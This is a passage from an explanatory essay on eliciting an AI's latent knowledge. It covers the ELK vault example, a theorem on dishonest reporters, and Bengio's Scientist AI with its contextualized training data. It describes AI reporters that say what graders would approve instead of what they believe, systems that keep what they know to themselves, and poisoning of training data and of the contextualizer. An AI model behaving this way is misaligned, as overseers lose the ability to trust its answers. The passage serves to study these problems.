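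### Answering the question or pleasing the grader

Suppose a model represents the supplement as having a 21% chance of working. Developers still have to train it to report that estimate, usually by grading its answers. A grade of "correct" is a claim by a grader who may be wrong, but developers train on it as if it were a fact. A grader who has read the same sales pages might approve the answer "yes, it improves sleep". The seller's incentive then affects the model's answers through the grader, even if the model had discounted the pages.

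The camera and diamond from an earlier section come from a classic account of this problem, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). It describes an imagined AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show after each action it might take. If the AI predicts that a thief will cover the lens with a picture, it must in some sense represent the theft. "Latent" means hidden from the people asking. Christiano, Cotra and Xu want to add a part, called a reporter, that will answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

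People can train the reporter only on cases where they know the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that such training might produce:

- The **direct translator** looks up what the AI has worked out about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and says that.

If people grade 1,000 training answers without mistakes, both reporters score 1,000, so the scores don't favour either one. If people instead make 20 mistakes that the AI can predict, the direct translator scores 980 and the simulator still scores 1,000, so the errors favour the simulator. When a thief later fools the camera in a way that no person would notice, the simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

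Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to get better training data. Each covers more cases, but a reporter that simulates people in a more sophisticated way still passes the new test. One person could operate the vault, secretly tamper with the camera, and then supply the true answers. This would catch a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful viewer who checks for every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could teach people more about the world so that they could grade harder cases, but the AI may learn things through training far more easily than anyone could explain them. People could even try to adopt the AI's own model of the world, but it might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond".

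### The weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Nobody measures sunshine, so the AI and its developers both have to infer it.

Friedl and colleagues define an answer as truthful if it matches the facts, and honest if it is what the AI itself considers most likely. For example, suppose a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they make a rare mistake, his call is honest but not truthful. Another referee is too cynical and wrongly believes that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he ignores their accurate reports and gets the call wrong. His call is also honest but not truthful.

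By this definition, an honest answer about the supplement is "no" whether the probability is 21% or 1%. A forecaster can instead report the probability itself, and some scoring rules make this the best policy. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers because chatbots mostly give those.

Truthfulness and honesty coincide for an AI with enough information and capability. As it gets better at its task, the probabilities in its model of the world approach the correct ones, and eventually the true answer is always its best guess. If a less capable AI is rewarded for every true answer, it too does best by giving its honest best guess. But developers can reward only what they judge to be true.

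In one version of the example, the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind". Suppose that the site is usually windy, and that the AI knows about the fault but the developers don't, so they grade answers by the reading. If the gauge jams during training, the AI is rewarded for answering "no wind" rather than for answering honestly. Friedl and colleagues prove that in such a case every AI that fully maximises its reward will be dishonest. This happens only if the grader's mistakes are predictable. If graders just make occasional random mistakes, telling the truth may still be the best way to earn reward.

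Their main theorem covers the case where the instrument jams only after training. It makes these assumptions:

- The AI and the developers divide up the world in the same way, so "wind" means the same to both.
- The AI makes no mistakes about the readings it receives.
- The grader never makes a mistake in training but does in some situation that training doesn't cover.
- For all the developers know, training could produce any AI that gives the best-rewarded answers in training.

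The proof compares the goal of giving true answers with the goal of giving answers the grader would approve. The grader is always right in training, so the same answers satisfy both goals. An AI that pursues the second goal therefore gets full marks, and by the last assumption, training might produce such an AI. Once the instrument jams, this AI says "no wind" even though its best guess is that the wind is blowing.

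As with the swap in Dawid and Skene's model, more data from the same situations can't help, because both goals fit all of it.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out certainty that the AI will be honest, but it doesn't show that a dishonest AI is likely. Its conclusion depends mostly on the last assumption, that developers can't tell which AI their method will produce. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the theorem wouldn't apply if developers could show that theirs favours honest reporters. Christiano and colleagues looked for ways to make training favour honest reporters and found counterexamples to those they considered, though they judged each method by its worst case.

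The first assumption makes the developers' task easier, so the real problem may be harder than the one in the theorem. If the AI's model of the world has nothing that corresponds to "wind" or "diamond", it is unclear what an honest answer would be.

The theorem also covers only feedback on behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest getting another kind of feedback from interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. A truth probe is an obvious candidate, but it learns from people's labels, so it has a similar weakness. It would also have to stay accurate in long conversations, where Lampinen and colleagues saw theirs reverse, and keep working after developers had trained the model to score well on it. Bengio and colleagues instead change the training text, marking claims as claims before the model learns from them.

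## Could a system be designed to record claims and facts separately?

The most complete plan for marking claims before a model learns from them is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are developing at LawZero. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that Bengio launched this Montreal nonprofit in June 2025 with $40 million in philanthropic funding. The Scientist AI would take a statement about the world and return the probability that it is true, whereas an ordinary language model produces text that a person might write.

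The idea was first called a "truthification pipeline". In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described a pipeline that would take the text ordinary models learn from and rewrite each sentence so that it is true. A proven theorem can stay in the form "X is true". A tweet, or even a claim in a scientific paper, becomes "someone wrote X", which is true whether or not X is.

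By March 2026, LawZero was calling this contextualization. *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of Ptolemy's claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth. The claim is false, but it is true that Ptolemy wrote it. The new name is better because the process only records who made a claim and in what circumstances, and doesn't make the claim true.

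### One sentence, from web page to answer

Bengio and colleagues define a contextualized dataset as one in which the syntax marks every record as exactly one of two kinds:

- A **factual observation** gives a directly measured value, the output of a computation that somebody ran, or a proven statement.
- A **communication act** records that a named agent uttered something, along with the source, the venue and the time.

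The system records anything that isn't clearly a measurement, a computation or a proof as a communication act. It does the same with utterances that can't be true or false, such as "Hello!", because the statement that Yoshua Bengio said "Hello!" is either true or false.

Their main example is a sentence from a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ) published by the Flat Earth Society. It would pass through the system roughly like this:

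1. The raw text reads, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²." On a flat Earth, this would explain why things fall, because the ground would be rising to meet them.
2. Contextualization turns the sentence into a record that the Society's FAQ stated this in 2025. The record is true, since the Society did state it.
3. A component called the Explainer proposes latent variables that might account for the record. One is compulsory, namely the bare statement that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward, in the syntax that the system also uses for proven facts.
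4. The Explainer can add others, such as that the Society's members sincerely think the Earth is flat, or that they need some account of falling that doesn't involve a round planet.
5. A neural network called the Predictor estimates how probable each of these statements is, and how probable the record would be if they were true. Training adjusts the network so that its explanations fit this record and all the others better.
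6. A user later asks, in factual syntax, whether the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The answer should be a probability close to zero. A user who asks whether the Society's next FAQ will repeat the claim should get a probability close to one.

The effect of the latent variables can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose the Predictor initially assigns a 10% probability to the claim that the Earth is accelerating upward. Without information about the Society, it might estimate that an FAQ would contain this statement 50% of the time if it is true and 1% of the time if it is false. That likelihood ratio of 50 raises the probability to 85%. Suppose the Explainer then adds that the authors are committed to a flat Earth and need a way to explain falling. They would publish the statement 95% of the time if it is true and 90% of the time if it is false, so the probability rises from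 10% to only 10.5%.

Measurements of gravity can then settle the question. Gravity is slightly weaker at the equator than at the poles, whereas a flat Earth accelerating upward at a constant rate would produce the same reading everywhere. If the observed readings had a 0.1% chance of occurring under the Society's account and a 99% chance otherwise, the probability that the account is true would fall to about 1 in 8,400.

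Bengio and colleagues require the Explainer to include the truth of the claim, but it may leave out the author's motive and reliability. In the example, whether the motive is included makes the difference between 10.5% and 85%. They expect training to favour an Explainer that finds the better explanation, and it probably would for a famous case like the flat Earth. But an Explainer that overlooked motives as readily as Gemma did in the whistleblower study would take a paid review at face value.

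The compulsory variable seems to have become more important as the design developed. In the 2025 talk, Bengio brought it up while answering an audience question about poisoned data. By July 2026 it was a formal requirement, and much of the argument depended on it. Without it, the system could become very good at predicting who says what but never estimate whether any of it is true.

### What the training aims at

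Training would penalise the Scientist AI not for mispredicting the next word but for departing from the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would reach from the same data:

*P*ₙ(*y* | *x*) = *P*₀(*y* | *x*, *D*ₙ)

Here *y* is the statement in question, *x* is the context, *D*ₙ is the dataset of *n* records, and *P*₀ is the prior, which should favour explanations with short descriptions. Bengio and colleagues require the training penalty to be zero if every answer matches this posterior and above zero otherwise, but they don't commit to a formula. Nobody could calculate the posterior exactly for a dataset of this size, so the Predictor would have to approximate it.

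They call the Predictor honest if it aims at the posterior and ignores what its answers will lead people to do. Its honest answer about the supplement would be 21%, whereas the definition Friedl and colleagues use counts a plain "no" as honest. An honest system can still be wrong, because poor data or a bad prior can make the posterior wrong.

The model also addresses filtered evidence, because it includes a variable for which statement ended up in the dataset for each record. The ideal posterior therefore accounts for the fact that a given trial reached the dataset and that others might not have. In principle, the system could treat a company's only trial differently from the one success the company chose to publish out of five trials. In practice, it would need a reasonable idea of how companies choose what to publish, which human readers often get wrong.

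(Bengio and colleagues also add a guardrail that withholds answers likely to cause harm, and they prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, provided that several further conditions hold.)

### Do facts explain more than motives?

The case for the system's accuracy depends on two assumptions that Bengio and colleagues support with informal arguments and want researchers to test.

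One of them, which they call "factual latent dominance", holds that, with enough data, the best explanations of what people say will typically give a central role to facts about the world. They offer several reasons. What people believe usually depends on how the world is, so facts come earlier in the causal chain than claims. One fact can also explain claims in many different places. And facts have to be consistent with one another, whereas it can be true both that one person made a claim and that another person denied it.

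The argument is partly that a system can compress claims better if it also represents the fact behind them. Suppose half of all supplements work, and ten unconnected reviewers each praise 90% of the ones that work and 10% of the ones that don't. Without a latent variable for whether a supplement works, a system needs one bit per review, or 10 bits per supplement. If it first uses one bit to record whether the supplement works, each review takes only about 0.47 bits, for a total of about 5.7 bits per supplement.

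But suppose that half of all makers pay for praise, and that reviewers praise 90% of the products whose makers pay and 10% of the rest. A variable for whether the maker pays then saves exactly as many bits as one for whether the product works. The assumption doesn't favour either variable, because "the maker pays for praise" is also a fact about the world. The assumption could therefore be correct while the system was wrong about whether the supplement works, which is the identifiability problem again. Krestnikov's results with consistent false rules are also a reason for caution, although his models learned by ordinary prediction and a different training method might do better.

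Bengio and colleagues rely on varied evidence to break such ties. A false account has to fit paraphrases, translations, measurements, contradictions and statements by people from different places and times, and they expect it to fail somewhere. This is convincing for the shape of the Earth, which affects navigation, satellites, time zones and much else, but less so for a new supplement, when the seller may have written nearly everything about it.

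### From theorems to psychology

The other assumption is that the system will interpret factual syntax as people intend it, even in fields with few verified facts. Most of the questions people care about are in such fields.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, Rob Wiblin asked whether the system could be trained without any verified facts. Bengio said no, explaining that verified facts mainly teach the system a way of speaking. The system learns nothing about human psychology from a theorem, but it learns how to express that something is true rather than that somebody said it. Users can then ask about psychology or politics in the same syntax.

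Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to carry over. First, language models can already interpret sentences they have never seen, because they have learned the words and how they combine. Second, the compulsory truth variable gives the Predictor practice in every field. When somebody makes a claim about psychology, for example, the Predictor has to estimate the probability that the claim itself is true, even though nobody supplies the answer.

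In fields with no verified facts, "X is true" could still gradually come to mean "well-informed people say X" without anyone noticing. Bengio named this kind of drift in 2025 when asked which part of the plan might prove hardest. He had arguments that it wouldn't happen but couldn't completely rule it out, and he suggested checking the system's understanding against that of an ordinary language model.

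The later paper proposes further tests, such as comparing the answers to "X" and "A said X", translating statements, and looking for contradictions. A system that had drifted might pass most of them, because well-informed people say the same things in French as in English and try not to contradict themselves. A better test would give the system only claims about some field, withhold the measurements, and ask about cases where most experts turned out to be wrong. Bengio and colleagues list tests in fields that the system knows mostly from people's claims, and these could take that form.

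Bengio expects that if the system fails to generalise, it will be unsure and give probabilities well away from 0 and 1. That would be a safe way to fail. But if the meaning of the system's factual syntax had drifted, it could confidently give an accurate answer to a different question from the one the user asked.

### Who decides what counts as verified?

Wiblin suggested that a database of established truths would alarm people trained in the humanities. Bengio replied that some hard facts are easy to get. Computers can check formal proofs, and anyone can run a program and record its output. He considers program outputs the most important source. Scientific observations, he said, need more care and perhaps their own syntax, because instruments are noisy and experimenters sometimes cheat. He was "pretty sure" that a small percentage of error wouldn't matter much.

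That is reasonable for random errors, but errors that come from incentives tend to point the same way. They would also be hard to correct, because the mathematics treats every record as certain. If a false statement is recorded as a factual observation, no later evidence can lower its probability in the ideal posterior. Later evidence can still discredit a claim recorded as a communication act, because that record only makes it certain that someone made the claim.

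Suppose the supplement company publishes a table of how long 60 customers slept. If somebody files the table as a measurement, the system has to accept every figure in it. Filing it as a communication act, which is the default, is safer. But if every medical trial were filed that way, the system would have hardly any verified facts about medicine. Bengio and colleagues expect the dataset to include observations from medical studies, so somebody will have to decide which studies qualify. They accept that some mistakes will get through, and suggest checking for suspicious records and making the system more cautious where safety is at stake.

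Contextualization also has no finished algorithm. Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but not how to do it. Real text contains many cases that are hard to classify, such as a newspaper quoting a company's summary of a university's trial, or a character in a novel giving medical advice.

An early version might leave much of the sorting to ordinary language models. Wiblin proposed using them to label who said what and, with some human oversight, to draw up a list of trusted facts. He suggested limiting the list at first to things that 99.9% of people would agree with. Bengio answered that this was "exactly the plan". This makes sense for a prototype, but wide agreement is not a measurement, a computation or a proof. A false belief that nearly everyone shared would go into the category that the system can't question.

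Moral claims raise a different difficulty, because philosophers disagree about whether they can be true or false at all. Contextualization avoids this dispute by recording "A said that torture is wrong", which is true or false on any view. But Bengio and colleagues don't promise that the system will arrive at the moral truth, if there is one.

### Authors who hide

Like the web addresses discussed earlier, a record can be accurate and still omit who is behind a claim. When a company selling peptides posts on Reddit as a satisfied customer, the correct record is that an account recommended peptides on a certain date. In his talk, Bengio said that developers would have to secure the pipeline so that text credited to a web page came from that page. This would prevent forged addresses, but it wouldn't reveal who was behind the account.

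The company's motive will never appear as a factual observation either. Bengio and colleagues say that intentions, thoughts and beliefs can't be observed, so the system can generally only infer how probable they are. They point out that the dataset and the prior still give each probability a definite value. The statement "an ideal reasoner would put the chance that the company's owner believes the claim between 60% and 70%" is therefore either true or false, and with enough computing power the system should get statements like that right.

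This gives questions about motive a correct answer, but the answer depends on the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations isn't enough to determine the answer. Two teams could therefore train systems on the same data with different priors and get different answers about the owner, even if both systems were perfectly honest in this sense.

### Writing aimed at the system

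Bengio and colleagues assume that nobody has chosen the data to bring about a particular effect once the system is in use. They leave this possibility out of their analysis because they think it would be difficult to do, especially with contextualization, and very unlikely to happen by accident.

Ordinary lying doesn't break this assumption. The Flat Earth Society can publish as much as it likes, as long as it isn't trying to influence the world through the Scientist AI. But the companies that posted on Reddit to change what chatbots recommend did nearly what the assumption excludes, and they would have the same reason to target this system.

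Fornasiere and colleagues imagine someone flooding the internet with the sentence "the Earth is flat". They say an ordinary model would come to repeat it unless developers corrected this after training. With contextualized data, each copy would only improve the system's understanding of the people who say such things. Wiblin doubted the comparison, since today's models don't endorse conspiracy theories just because many people do. Bengio agreed about conspiracy theories that a model recognises, but said prejudices shared by most people were a better example because models do pick those up.

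The copies could also change what the system believes about the world, not only its understanding of people. If a contextualized claim never changed the system's view of the world, the system couldn't learn history from history books. Independent claims ought to count as evidence, so a seller who can make a thousand pages look independent may still be able to shift the answer. Contextualization lets the system represent the possibility that one company wrote all thousand pages, but the system still has to work out from the pages whether it did.

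Bengio and colleagues make a more modest case for resistance to poisoned data. A planted record shows only that some source produced the text, and the system then weighs the truth of its claim against other explanations for the text. They warn that this doesn't rule out attacks on the contextualizer itself. A dishonest seller would have an obvious reason to attack it, because getting one claim recorded as a fact would help the seller more than many fake reviews.

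### What might stay inside the network

Since the latent variables have names in ordinary English, a user can ask about them directly without probing the network's internal activity. Bengio and colleagues think this helps elicit what the system has worked out. The Explainer must also state what it relies on, and the probabilities of those statements affect the answer. If it gave a plausible explanation that didn't support the conclusion, the probabilities should be inconsistent, and training would penalise that.

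They acknowledge that this solves only part of the problem, because the network might hold information that it never puts into words. In his talk, Bengio described the resulting honesty as lopsided. If the system had enough data and computing power, a user could trust a confident "true" or "false". An "unknown" would be harder to interpret, since the system might have worked out the truth and not reported it.

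Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem is about systems that developers train by grading answers, so it doesn't apply directly. But verifiers would accept every verified fact in the dataset, so the system can't learn from those facts alone whether the factual syntax means that a statement is true or that verifiers would accept it.

### Experiments planned

The July 2026 paper contains no experiments. In the accompanying announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the argument as a formal case that rests on assumptions and says the team proposes experiments to test them. In November, Be Giant still described the system as one researchers were building.

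Bengio outlined two kinds of experiment to 80,000 Hours. In one, his team would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch on contextualized data and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same text. In the other, they would fine-tune a larger existing model and measure whether it deceived people less as training went on. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, but the mathematical guarantees assume training from scratch.

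Most of the open models the team tried did worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had tuned them too closely to those benchmarks. That makes it hard to tell whether contextualized training reduces a model's ability or only lowers an inflated score.

Slocum and colleagues' models absorbed false claims despite explicit warnings, which suggests another inexpensive test. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of a model on the documents with warnings and another on versions that attribute every sentence to its source, then ask both copies about the claims. If the second copy absorbed them just as thoroughly, rewriting the text would not be enough, and keeping claims separate from facts would depend on the new training penalty.

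### What each approach needs from outside

Explicit source-reliability networks, such as Bovens and Hartmann's model or the system that Google's researchers ran on the web, are a simpler way to work toward the same goal. People choose the variables, typically whether each claim is true and how reliable each source is, and decide how they are connected. Anyone can then check the calculation. But the network includes only what its designers thought of. Google's method, for example, had no variable for what a source stood to gain.

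The Scientist AI would be something like a reliability network in which any English sentence can be a variable and a neural network selects the useful ones. It could add the variable "the seller paid for these reviews" even if nobody had planned for it. But nobody could check the whole calculation, and because it would be approximate, it might fail in cases that a small reliability network gets exactly right.

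Ordinary language models have the advantage of already existing, and in simple scenarios their answers account for a speaker's motives much as people's do. Bengio agrees that they probably represent truth internally, because doing so helps them predict, but he objects that they answer questions with what some person or character would say. This is a little unfair, since a user can ask a model for a probability and often get a sensible one. However, the model learned to give that answer from people's writing and approval, so it has no separate syntax for asking what is true apart from what people say.

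None of the three can do without help from outside the text:

| Approach | What people must supply |
|---|---|
| Source-reliability network | The variables and how they depend on one another, a record of which source made each claim, and either some known answers or the assumption that most sources do better than chance |
| Ordinary model that reasons about sources | The source of each page when the model reads it, a prompt or training that makes it consider motives, and graders who can recognise a right answer |
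| Scientist AI | A prior, a dataset that sorts claims from facts correctly, accurate source labels, a core of verified facts, and data that nobody chose in order to manipulate the system |

The kind of fact matters as well as the number. The Scientist AI might learn its factual syntax perfectly from a million proofs and program outputs, but these wouldn't help it decide whether 90 favourable reviews of a supplement came from people who slept well or from people the seller had rewarded. For that it would need a few trials of similar supplements, run by somebody with nothing to sell, just as a much simpler network would.
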